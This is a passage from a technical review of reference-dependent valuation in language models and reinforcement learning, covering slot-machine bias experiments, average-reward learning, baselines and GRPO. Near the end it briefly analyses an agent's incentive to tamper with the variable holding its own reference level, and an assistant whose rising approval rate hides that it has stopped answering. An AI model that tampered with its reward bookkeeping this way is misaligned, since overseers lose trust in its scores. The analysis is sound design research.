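| Certain and risky payoffs from $10 to $44, four pairs | 50.0% | 57.7%* | 72.1%* |

The task with triplets could not reveal a bias, because its transfer test never paired a former winner with a better-paying former loser. The models showed a bias in two of the other four tasks with the neutral prompt, and in all four with comparisons. In the last task, one machine paid $27 four times out of five and $12 otherwise, while the other always paid $26. The first machine paid less on average ($24) but won most rounds. The models tended to favour such frequent winners, as people do.

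### How much weight the comparison gets

Hayes and colleagues described the models' choices with nearly the same mixture that Bavard and colleagues had used for people:

$$v(x) = (1-\omega)\,x^{\text{ABS}} + \omega\,x^{\text{REL}}$$

Both terms run from 0 to 1. The absolute term is a payoff's position within the range of all payoffs seen so far, and the relative term is its position within the range of the current round. In a pair, the higher payoff therefore has a relative value of 1 and the lower one 0. An ordinary prediction-error rule then turns these values into expectations.

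In the dollar task, ignoring random variation, the payoffs run from $15 to $36, a range of $21. The $18 machine has an absolute value of 3/21 and a relative value of 1, while the $21 machine has an absolute value of 6/21 and a relative value of 0. The learner values the $18 machine more when ω exceeds 1/8, so it can choose wrongly even with almost seven-eighths of the weight on absolute value.

Averaged over all tasks and models, the estimate of ω was 0.109 with the neutral prompt and 0.257 with comparisons in the prompt. In the dollar task, these weights would make having won in the learning phase worth about $2.60 and $7.30 respectively. But with comparisons, three of the four models strongly preferred the $18 machine to one paying $33, which by the same arithmetic requires a weight above 0.42. The average over five tasks therefore probably understates the weight in the dollar task.

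Unlike the other tasks, the one-point task was best described by a purely absolute rule. The fitted rules learned about three times as fast from outcomes that confirmed an expectation as from outcomes that contradicted it, and in this task that alone can produce the bias. Wins count extra for an option that wins 40 percent of the time and is paired with a weaker one, while failures count extra for an option that wins 60 percent of the time and is paired with a stronger one. If this effect is large enough, the first option's learned value can exceed the second's without any reference level.

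GPT-4 had the strongest relative bias overall, even though it also had the highest accuracy in the transfer test (0.847). In a version of the dollar task with only two pairs, it chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in only one of 57 runs.

Training on human feedback does not seem to be necessary for the bias either. Gemma-7B, a model that had only learned to predict text, chose former winners 61 percent of the time with the neutral prompt and 91 percent when the prompt included comparisons. A perfect chooser would have chosen them 62.5 percent of the time. Hayes and colleagues also examined the 3,072 units in the model's last hidden layer, the final stage of processing before the output. With the neutral prompt, the activity of 3 percent of the units tracked differences in relative value and 19 percent tracked differences in absolute value. With comparisons, 72 percent tracked relative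 value and 2 percent tracked absolute value. The wording of the prompt therefore changed both the kind of value the network represented and the options it chose.

### Newer models

All of these models are now outdated, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a re-pairing test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer studies measure other things, and their results conflict on whether reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are less biased.

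*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tests 20 language models on choices between risky prospects. The reasoning models came close to maximizing expected payoff, and their choices did not depend on whether the prompt described outcomes as gains or losses. Conversational models were less rational and responded to the framing. Comparisons between open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) finds no advantage for reasoning models on 30 test items for cognitive biases. They scored 0.031 higher on a measure of bias size than matched models without reasoning, a difference compatible with zero. Most of the biases it measured ran in the opposite direction from the human bias.

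Asking for an estimate of the payoffs removed the bias in 2024, so a model that works out the averages unprompted would probably pass the simple dollar task. This prediction is untested, and it is less certain for a long, messy record whose average is hard to compute.

Newer models can still get stuck on one option when they learn from rewards. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek chose between two options that were rewarded equally often. The models nearly always tried the option labelled X first, and often kept choosing it after an early reward. With the least random settings, Gemini-2.5 chose X in 61 percent of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points, so in many runs it must have chosen the same option almost every time. This looks more like the habit that Wagner and colleagues found in people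 than like relative valuation.

### Learning that ends with the prompt

A model that reads a list of rewards may not learn from them as a reinforcement learner does. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, gave six models records of earlier attempts at a task together with the rewards. Reversing the rewards, randomizing them or leaving them out hardly changed how much the models improved. Hayes and colleagues' models must have used the payoffs, because the slot machines were named with random letters and nothing else in the prompt distinguished good machines from bad ones. Still, Kwon and Koh's result is a reason not to treat the fitted learning rule as a description of what happens inside the network, because a quite different process could also reproduce the models' choices.

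No model's weights changed in these experiments, and each run began with a fresh list, so a preference for machine B ended with the prompt that produced it. The bias is therefore evidence of reference-dependent valuation, but not of lasting value drift. Testing whether such a preference can become permanent would require experiments that update the weights.

The models' goal does not seem to have changed even within a run. When they had to estimate the payoffs before choosing, their choices followed the actual amounts almost perfectly. This suggests a faulty estimate of which machine paid more, rather than a goal other than money. An operator who saw only the transfer choices could easily confuse the two.

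A system with memory could keep the faulty estimate for longer. Suppose a purchasing assistant records after each order which of two suppliers was cheaper, but not their prices. Months later, it has to choose between the cheaper supplier from an expensive pair and the more expensive one from a cheap pair. Based on its notes, it would choose the first, even if the second charges half as much. Careful reasoning can't recover prices the assistant never recorded, but an operator can prevent the error by having it store them.

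## Theory: average reward and baselines as learned reference levels

The purchasing assistant goes wrong because its notes record comparisons but not prices. Designers of learning algorithms often discard absolute levels on purpose, because subtracting a reference level can help an agent represent values with limited precision and learn from noisy samples.

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker analyzed the precision problem for people. They modeled happiness as a measuring instrument that evolved to rank actions, with a minimum and maximum reading. In their model, a person cannot tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by too little. They derived the happiness function that leads such a person to the most productive choices.

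Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 1 and she notices differences of at least 0.05. One valley yields 500 calories an hour and another yields 530. If her scale covers 0 to 1,000 calories, the valleys score 0.50 and 0.53, and she can't tell which is better. If the scale covers only 450 to 550, they score 0.5 and 0.8. But in a good season, when the valleys yield 900 and 930, both score 1 on the narrow scale, so she can't tell them apart unless the scale moves up with the season.

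In Rayo and Becker's solution, happiness jumps from its minimum to its maximum at a single threshold, close to what the person can expect to achieve. Any information about what is achievable moves the threshold, including the person's own past results and those of neighbours, since a good harvest next door suggests good weather. The same calculation therefore produces both habituation and comparison with peers, and happiness keeps returning to its long-run mean. The derivation depends on the limits it assumes, and it is not evidence that human happiness evolved this way. But it does explain how a constantly moving reference level could serve an unchanging goal, such as the forager's goal of getting as much food as possible in every season.

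### Average reward and differential value

In reinforcement learning, the natural reference level is the *average reward*, the long-run reward per step under a given policy. The *differential value* of a state is how much more total reward than average the agent expects when it starts there. For a policy π, Naik and colleagues define the two as

$$r(\pi) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T]}{T}, \qquad \tilde v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(R_1 - r(\pi)) + (R_2 - r(\pi)) + \cdots \,\big|\, S_0 = s\big]$$

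In their three-state loop, the only reward is the 3 for moving from A to B, so the average reward is 1. Starting from A, the rewards minus the average repeat 2, −1, −1, so the running total cycles through 2, 1, 0 and never converges. The convention in such cases is to take the mean of the running totals, which gives A a differential value of 1. The totals from B cycle through −1, −2, 0, and those from C through −1, 1, 0, so their differential values are −1 and 0.

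Most algorithms estimate discounted values instead, and these contain the same information plus a large constant. According to a result that David Blackwell proved in 1962, the discounted value of a state is

$$v^{\gamma}_\pi(s) = \frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + \tilde v_\pi(s) + e^{\gamma}_\pi(s)$$

The first term is the same in every state. The last is an error that goes to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1. For state A the pieces are as follows, where the centred value is the discounted value minus the shared term:

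| Discount factor | Discounted value of A | Shared term | Centred value | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 5 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 11.07 | 10 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 101.01 | 100 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, states A, B and C are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A neural network whose estimates are off by 1 percent could easily rank C above A. After centring, a 1 percent error in the value of A is only about 0.01, and the gap between A and C is still about 1. This is the forager's problem again, with approximation error in place of dull senses. (In simulations, centring speeds up learning most when the discount factor is close to 1.)

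Naik and colleagues also prove that the centred values average zero when each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it. If the reward for every move in the loop rose by 10, the average reward would rise from 1 to 11, but the differential values would still be 1, −1 and 0. An observer who saw only the differential values would conclude that the agent was no better off, because the improvement appears only in the average reward, which the agent stores separately.

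The shared term doesn't affect how an agent compares states under one policy, but it differs between policies and matters most when comparing them. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, use a task with two loops of five steps each. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, while going right gives a reward of 2 at the end of the loop. The average reward is 0.2 for always going left and 0.4 for always going right, so an agent that maximizes average reward goes right. A discounting agent goes right only if 2γ⁴ is more than 1, which requires a discount factor above about 0.84. With γ = 0.8 it prefers the smaller reward, because the error term is then large enough to determine the choice. Subtracting the average would not change this preference.

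Maximizing average reward ignores one-off rewards. Suppose two policies both earn 1 per step in the long run, but the second also collects a single reward of 50 along the way. Their averages are identical because a one-off reward adds nothing to an average over an infinite future. The second policy's differential value at the start is 50 higher, so an agent that uses differential value to break ties will choose it. Researchers call a policy that wins this tie-break *bias-optimal*. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* reports Sridhar Mahadevan's finding that some average-reward algorithms of the time did not always learn such policies.

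### Learning the average from rewards or from prediction errors

An agent has to estimate its average reward while it is learning everything else. The simplest way is the running average from reward centring, with step size β:

$$\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \beta\,(R - \bar R)$$

The alternative is to use the prediction error δ. After taking action A in state S, receiving R and arriving in S′, the agent in Wan and colleagues' *Differential Q-learning* computes

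$$\delta = R - \bar R + \max_{a'} Q(S',a') - Q(S,A)$$

and then makes two corrections with it:

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta$$

There is no discount factor, since subtracting the average already stops the values from growing without limit. The constant η sets how fast the average moves compared with the values.

The two methods differ within a single trip around the three-state loop. Suppose all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5, η = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Each state has only one action, so it has only one value.

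| Move | Reward | Prediction error | Updated value | Average from errors | Average from rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3.00 | A: 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B to C | 0 | −0.30 | B: −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| C to A | 0 | 1.23 | C: 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

On the third move the agent receives no reward, so the running average of rewards falls. But the agent has arrived in A, which it has already learned to value, so the prediction error is positive and the other estimate rises.

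The estimates also behave differently once they are correct. With an average of 1 and values of 1, −1 and 0, the prediction error is zero on every move, so the average and the values stop changing. The running average still rises from 1 to 1.2 after the reward of 3, then falls to 1.08 and 0.97.

The more important difference appears in *off-policy* learning, where an agent learns about one policy from the behaviour of another. This is common, for instance when an agent explores at random or learns from old logs. In the two-loop task, Wan and colleagues estimated the average reward of a policy that picks left or right with equal probability. The true value is 0.3, but their data came from a policy that went left 90 percent of the time, and a running average of the rewards in those data settles at 0.22.

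The standard remedy is to weight each update by the target policy's probability of taking the action divided by the other policy's. Here that makes the estimate worse, lowering it to 0.14. The immediate reward for going left gets a weight of 5/9, while the reward of 2 at the end of the right-hand loop gets a weight of 1 because it comes in a state with only one action. Naik and colleagues point out that this weighting corrects for which actions the other policy takes but not for which states it reaches.

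Learning from prediction errors avoids the problem because the values carry the delayed reward back to the moment of choice. When the agent goes right, the weight is 5 and the prediction error already includes the value of the next state. In this task, Wan and colleagues' estimates of both the average and the values converged to the correct answers.

With discounting, the learned level is not quite the average reward even after learning has finished. For a case where the policy visits every state and action equally often, Naik and colleagues show that it settles at the true average multiplied by

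$$\frac{\eta\,N}{1-\gamma+\eta\,N}$$

where N is the number of combinations of state and action. In the three-state loop with η = 0.2, this is 0.86 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.98 at 0.99. An error of k in the reference level adds k/(1−γ) to every value, so at 0.9 each centred value is about 1.4 too high. The ranking of the states is unaffected.

### From R-learning to the 2026 proofs

The idea of learning an average alongside the values goes back to Schwartz (1993), in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*. Schwartz doubted that most researchers discounted because they really cared less about later rewards, and proposed *R-learning* to show that they did not need to. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, describe its two steps. The first corrects the value of the latest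 action, just as in Differential Q-learning. The second moves the average, ρ, by a fraction β of a slightly different error:

$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \max_{a} Q(s,a) - \rho$$

R-learning updates its estimate of average reward only when the agent chooses the action it currently considers best. Otherwise, occasional experiments with bad actions would lower the estimate below what the learned policy earns.

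Schwartz gave no proof that R-learning converges, and according to the 1996 survey it seemed to have trouble on some problems. In 2001, Jinane Abounadi, Dimitri Bertsekas and Vivek Borkar proved convergence for a related method, RVI Q-learning. It subtracts a number computed from the value estimates themselves, such as the current value of one chosen state and action, rather than a separately stored average. This number converges to the best achievable average reward. However, somebody has to choose the reference. In a queueing task with 88 possible references, Wan and colleagues found that the speed of learning depended heavily on the choice, and that the good references were situations the agent often met under the best policy. Choosing well is therefore difficult, because a designer who could identify those situations would already know much of the solution.

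Wan and colleagues proved that Differential Q-learning converges by showing that it belongs to the same family of methods. Each update changes the estimated average by η times the change it makes to one of the values, so the total change in the estimate is always η times the change in the sum of the values. In the loop example, where η is 0.2, the three values sum to 1.965 after one trip, and 0.2 times 1.965 is 0.393, the estimate of the average in the table. When the estimate reaches 1, the values must sum to 5, so they settle at 2.67, 0.67 and 1.67 instead of 1, −1 and 0. The differences between the values are correct, but their overall level depends on the arbitrary choice of η and starting estimates.

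The proof requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it keeps trying every action in every state, and that its step sizes shrink over time at a rate that depends on how often it has tried each action. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) relaxes the first condition by allowing some states that the agent eventually leaves for good, whatever it does. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (2025) extends the theory to actions that take varying amounts of time.

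The condition on step sizes had long separated the theory from practice. It requires a counter for every state, which practitioners don't keep and can't keep when the agent sees only some features of each state. In *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning*, Blaser, Wang and Zhang (2026) removed the need for counters in the simpler task of evaluating a fixed policy from data generated by that policy. For off-policy evaluation, they proved convergence only under extra conditions, such as a small enough η. These conditions are probably stricter than necessary. In a 5 × 5 grid, their explicit formula for a safe η gave zero, yet the algorithm converged for a wide range of values. They leave Differential Q-learning, where the policy changes as the agent learns, to future work.

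A proof of convergence in the limit does not establish how fast learning converges. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning*, prove that after n rounds of learning, the policy's expected shortfall from the best average reward is at most a constant divided by n. Their result also implies that the error in the learned values shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of n, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on that error. In an earlier analysis with equally weak assumptions, halving the bound required multiplying the number of rounds by more than a thousand.

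The constant is enormous, however, because it grows with the sixth power of a quantity K, which depends on how long it takes to move between states and on the gap in average reward between the best policies and the next best. If the longest trip takes 10 steps on average and the gap is 0.01, K is at least 3,131 and its sixth power is at least about 10²¹. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing at realistic numbers of rounds, although actual learning may be much faster. Each round also uses a simulator to update every action in every state, which an agent that experiences only one sequence of events cannot do.

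A single average makes sense only if mistakes are reversible. In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) give the example of a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb back up. From then on, the best it can achieve may be lower than before. Their algorithm divides the states into regions within which the agent can move freely, learns a separate average for each, and then solves a higher-level problem of whether to stay in a region or leave it. The slot machine experiments suggest that without this last step, an agent that judged every reward against its current region's average would not detect that it was worse off at the bottom of the slope. Yu and Heidt avoid this by keeping the averages and comparing them. The algorithm requires advance knowledge of which moves are possible, but not of their rewards, so Yu and Heidt suggest that the same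 division into regions could remain useful when preferences change.

All these guarantees for learning a policy assume that the environment stays the same, and they rely on step sizes that shrink towards zero. A continually learning agent can't use such step sizes, because it would adapt too slowly when rewards change. If an agent has averaged its rewards over a million steps and they suddenly rise from 1 to 2, the average over its whole history is still only 1.001 a thousand steps later. A running average with a fixed β of 0.01 would be almost 2 by then. Shtossel and colleagues make the same criticism of an older algorithm that divides total reward by total time.

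Large fixed steps can make learning unstable. Kim, Cho and Laber (2025), in *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning*, ran a standard method on a problem with 100 states and found that the estimates oscillated without improving at a step size of 1.8. A step that large moves the average 180 percent of the way to each new reward, so it always overshoots. They divide the step for the average by one plus its own size, which reduces 1.8 to about 0.64, and apply a similar correction to the values. With these corrections, an agent with a fixed step size can track a changing world more safely, but its reference level will always be somewhat noisy and out of date.

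### Baselines in policy-gradient methods

Many algorithms, including most of those that train language models, adjust the policy directly instead of reading it off a table of values. The basic version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. After the agent takes action a in state s and receives reward R, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

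The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the reward exceeds the baseline b, and in the opposite direction if the reward is below b.

Williams showed that the baseline makes no difference to the average update, provided that it does not depend on the action. The proof takes one line. The baseline's contribution to the expected update is proportional to

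$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step holds because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. The second holds because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline's contributions therefore cancel across actions in expectation. The baseline can vary between states and change during training, as long as it does not depend on the action the agent takes.

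In *Relative Value Learning*, Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) use this argument to eliminate absolute values. They train a network to predict only the difference in value between two states, which leaves an unknown constant in every update for a given stretch of play. The constant cancels on average, but a large one makes the updates noisier. Their method performed competitively with a standard one on 49 Atari games, which is good evidence that an agent can learn complex behaviour without representing how good its situation is in absolute terms.

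To illustrate the effect on noise, suppose a chat assistant chooses between two replies with equal probability, and the better reply always earns 0.9 and the weaker one 0.7. Let θ be the log-odds of choosing the better reply, and let α be 1. The table lists the change in θ for three baselines. A positive change makes the better reply more likely.

| Baseline | After the better reply | After the weaker reply | Average |
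|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| 0.8 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 1.5 | −0.30 | +0.40 | +0.05 |

All three baselines give the same average update. With a baseline of 0.8, which is the average reward, the updates have no noise. With the other two, individual updates are six to eight times as large as the average update and often point in the wrong direction.

In *Beyond Variance Reduction*, Wesley Chung, Valentin Thomas and colleagues (2021) showed that baselines affect learning in ways that noise, long the standard explanation, does not account for. The baselines of 0.1 and 1.5 are equally noisy, but they lead to different behaviour. With the low baseline, any reply the assistant tries becomes more likely, including the weaker one. If it draws the weaker reply once, the probability of the better reply falls from 50 to 43 percent, so it is more likely to draw the weaker one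 again. With the high baseline, any reply it tries becomes less likely, so it keeps alternating between the two. Chung and colleagues call the first kind of learning committal and the second non-committal.

A committal learner can become stuck. If a run of bad luck pushes the probability of the better reply down to 1 percent, the average update is 0.002, a twenty-fifth of what it was at the start. The assistant rarely tries the better reply, so it rarely gets the chance to learn that it is better. Chung and colleagues prove that this can be permanent. In a problem with three options, a learner using the baseline with the least noise has a positive probability of settling on an inferior option for good, while a noisier baseline leads to the best option with certainty.

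The expected update in Williams's proof is an average over the actions that the *current* policy might take. It does not determine which policy the agent will have after a thousand sampled actions, each of which changes the odds of the next. A baseline shift can therefore affect what an agent ends up favouring, even though the reward rule is the same and subtracting the baseline preserves every comparison. Chung and colleagues' theorem covers a very small problem and a special form of update, the natural gradient, so it is only weak evidence about how often this happens in large models.

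### The group baseline in language-model training

When a language model learns to solve problems, some prompts are much harder than others, so one running average for all of them would be a poor baseline. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm scores each one against the rest of its group:

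$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The score A replaces R − b in the policy update. GRPO also limits how far each update can move the model.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a prompt, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, and each incorrect answer scores −0.58. If the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, each correct answer scores only 0.58 and the incorrect one scores −1.73. If all four answers are correct or all four are incorrect, every difference from the mean is zero and the prompt contributes no signal.

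The algorithm computes this reference level afresh for every prompt from the model's current answers, so it rises with the model's ability without any lag. A correct answer to a problem that was once hard for the model still earns a reward of 1, but its score shrinks as the model succeeds more often. *DAPO* (2025), by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, deals with the resulting waste of computation by discarding prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong and drawing new ones until the batch is full.

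Subtracting the group mean is nearly harmless. The mean includes each answer's own reward, so the baseline is not strictly independent of the action, but this only scales the average update by (G − 1)/G, or three quarters for a group of four. Each prompt has its own baseline, as each pair of slot machines did, but the model never has to choose between answers to different prompts, so it faces no transfer test.

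Dividing by the standard deviation changes nothing important within a group, because it scales every score by the same factor. Across groups, it removes differences in stakes, much as range normalization does in models of human choice. If a grader gives continuous scores and four answers get 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the best one gets a normalized score of 1.73, the same as if it had been the only correct answer, even though the 0.01 difference may be pure noise in the grader.

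The division also changes how much different prompts count. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is close to √(p(1−p)). This is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero at both ends, so dividing by it gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard for the current model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias and propose a version of GRPO without the division. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What Is the Objective of Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning?*, show that the division changes what the algorithm maximizes from the average of p across prompts to the average of arcsin(√p), which is steepest near p = 0 and p = 1.

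Both functions rise with p, so a change that raises success on every prompt increases both. But one can rise while the other falls when a change helps one prompt and hurts another, which is common because the same weights produce all the answers. Suppose an update raises success on geometry problems from 50 to 53 percent and lowers it on algebra problems from 95 to 93 percent, with equal numbers of each. The average success rate rises by half a point. With the division, however, a percentage point counts about 2.3 times as much at 95 percent as at 50 percent, so the loss in algebra outweighs the gain in geometry and training pushes against the change.

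The weights depend on the model's own success rates, so they change as it learns. Early in training, when the model solves half the problems of each kind, giving up two points in algebra for three in geometry would be a net gain under GRPO's weights. Once it solves 95 percent of the algebra problems, the same trade is a net loss, although the checker has applied the same rule throughout.

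## Theory: when a moving reference level changes what an agent prefers

Reward centring and most policy-gradient methods use the reference level only to compute updates, and the agent's objective is still to collect reward. But an agent that maximises relative reward may turn down a high reward today if it can foresee that accepting it would raise tomorrow's reference level. A traveller reasons in the same way when they turn down a free upgrade because economy class would feel worse afterwards.

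### An agent that foresees its own adaptation

The two results below are worked out here, not taken from the literature. Let the reference level b be a running average of the rewards r, as in reward centring, with step size β:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \beta\,(r_t - b_t)$$

The agent knows this rule and maximises the sum of r − b. Suppose that its future is infinite and that it discounts by γ per step. Write R for the discounted sum of rewards and B for the discounted sum of reference levels. Multiplying the rule by γ^(t+1) and adding up over all steps gives

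$$B - b_0 = \gamma(1-\beta)\,B + \gamma\beta\,R$$

Solving for B and subtracting it from R gives

$$R - B = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,R - b_0}{1-\gamma+\gamma\beta}$$

The agent ranks reward streams exactly as it would without a reference level, because the starting level b₀ contributes the same amount whatever the agent does and every reward is multiplied by the same factor, (1−γ)/(1−γ+γβ). With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, this factor is 0.18. A reward of 1 raises all later reference levels, which subtracts 0.82 in discounted terms. This share is the same for every reward because an infinite future always follows.

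Now suppose that the agent counts only T steps and does not discount. The rule says that each relative reward equals the next change in b divided by β, so the sum depends only on where b starts and ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t - b_t) = \frac{b_{T+1} - b_1}{\beta}$$

The agent therefore prefers reward streams that leave its reference level as high as possible at the end, and late rewards raise the final level most. The table shows three streams with β = 0.5 and b starting at 0. Losses count double in the last column.

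| Rewards | Reference levels | Relative rewards | Sum | Sum with losses doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 0, 1.5, 0.75 | 3, −1.5, −0.75 | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0, 0.15, 0.225 | 0.3, 0.15, 0.075 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

If the agent simply subtracts the reference level from each reward, it prefers a reward of 2 at the end to a reward of 3 at the start. The late reward also raises the reference level, but only after the agent has counted its last reward, so the increase doesn't reduce the total.

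Economists have used the same updating rule to model habits. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, combined it with a curved value function and asked how a consumer should spread a fixed budget over time. If the consumer adapts but does not satiate, and starts with a low enough reference level, the best plan is to consume more each period. The curvature makes some early consumption worthwhile, whereas the agent above, with its linear value function, would save everything for the last period.

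Discounting does not remove the effect if there is a fixed end. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, a reward in the last step keeps its full weight, one in the step before keeps 55 percent of its weight, and one far from the end keeps 18 percent. A continually learning agent with no scheduled end would behave much as in the infinite case, but one whose score restarts every quarter would have a reason to shift rewards towards the end of the quarter.

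Both results require foresight, since an agent that treats the current reference level as given chooses as if there were none. But an agent trained to maximise relative reward could learn from experience that high rewards now reduce its relative reward later, even if nobody told it how the reference level moves.

The term in b₀ also gives a far-sighted agent a reason to tamper with its reference level. In the example, lowering the level by 1 adds 1.82 to the agent's discounted score, while earning a reward of 1 adds 0.18. The ratio is always 1/(1−γ), so it is 10 here and 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent can edit the variable or the notes that hold its reference level, resetting the level may raise its score far more than doing its job.

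### Losses that count double

Weighting losses more heavily than gains can reverse a ranking even when the end of the period has no special role. In the table, when gains and losses count equally, the stream 3, 0, 0 scores 0.75 and a steady 0.3 scores 0.525. Doubling the weight on losses lowers the first score to −1.5 and leaves the second unchanged. The first score falls because the early reward raises the reference level, which turns the two zero-reward steps after it into losses. The agent then prefers the steady stream, even though its total reward is 0.9 and the other stream's is 3.

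The agent's choice also depends on the starting level. If b starts at 3 instead of 0, the doubled sums are −9 for the early reward and −9.45 for the steady stream, so the agent prefers the early reward again. With plain subtraction, the early reward leads by 0.225 from either starting point. The baseline shift changes the agent's choice between two unchanged reward streams only because of the kink.

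When losses count double, an infinite future no longer guarantees that the ranking is preserved. For an agent with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5 that would otherwise receive nothing, a single reward of 1 brings a gain of 1 and later losses of 0.82. Doubling the losses makes the total −0.64, so the agent would refuse a free reward. This happens whenever γ(1+β) is more than 1. For a patient agent with γ = 0.99, a β of just over 0.01 is enough, so slow adaptation does little to prevent the reversal. The reversal depends on later rewards falling below the raised reference level. If the agent's rewards are going to keep rising anyway, they stay above that level and the extra weight on losses never applies.

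### Stopping and staying silent

Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step doesn't change which option an agent prefers when all options last equally long, but it can when their lengths differ. Suppose a repair robot can take a long job that gives a reward of 2 per step for three steps, or a short one that gives 4 in a single step. The totals are 6 and 4. With a baseline of 1.5 per step they become 1.5 and 2.5, so the robot switches to the short job. If another job is always waiting, this is the right choice, because the robot can earn the average reward in each step it saves. If the robot shuts down after one job, it gets 2 less reward by switching. If the baseline rises above 2, every step of the long job counts as a loss, so the robot will quit partway through if it can.

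An option to abstain causes a similar problem when its score is fixed at zero. For example, an assistant may either answer or stay silent. An approved answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. On each occasion, the chance that an answer would be approved is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The assistant answers only when that chance is higher than the average for the answers it gave in the previous round.

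| Round | Speaks if chance exceeds | Share of occasions | Approval rate | Approvals per 100 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 37.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% | 87.5% | 21.9 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 12.5% | 93.75% | 11.7 |

In each round the assistant stops giving the worse half of the answers it gave in the previous round, which raises the average and therefore the reference level for the next round. It ends up giving almost no answers, although the reward rule has not changed and its answers are as good as ever. An operator who tracked only the approval rate would think it was improving.

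This happens because the algorithm subtracts the baseline, b, from the reward for speaking but not from the reward for silence. If it subtracts b from both, the assistant compares p − b with −b, where p is the chance of approval, and keeps speaking. Counting each silence as a zero in the average only partly fixes the problem, because the threshold then settles at √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and the assistant speaks on 59 percent of occasions. Silence may have some real value, since bad answers waste people's time. The designers of a code editor such as Cursor, whose model can decline to make a suggestion, have to decide how much. But they should set that value as a fixed reward instead of letting it drift upwards with the assistant's recent success.

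### Expectations as the reference level

In these examples the reference level follows past reward. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) proposes that people instead compare outcomes with what they recently expected. A person who misses a concert she had planned to attend feels a loss that someone who never planned to go does not, although neither has lost anything she owned.

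In their model, utility is the worth of the outcome itself plus a gain–loss term, in which losses count λ times as much as gains. If the person was unsure what would happen, she compares the outcome with each outcome she had thought possible, weighted by its probability. For someone who expected either $0 or $100, receiving $50 is a gain compared with $0 and a loss compared with $100.

A person's plans and expectations depend on each other, so Kőszegi and Rabin look for a *personal equilibrium*, a plan that she would still want to carry out once she expects to. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $100 to her, and she weighs gains relative to her expectations as much as the outcome itself, and losses twice as much. If she expects to buy the shoes, going home without them counts as a loss, and by their formula she will pay up to $150. If she expects not to buy them, spending the money counts as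 a loss, and she will pay at most $67. At prices in between, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria.

If she can choose among the self-fulfilling plans, her best choice is to buy when the price is below $100, just as she would without a reference level. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that this holds generally when outcomes are certain, provided that sensitivity to gains and losses does not diminish as they get larger.

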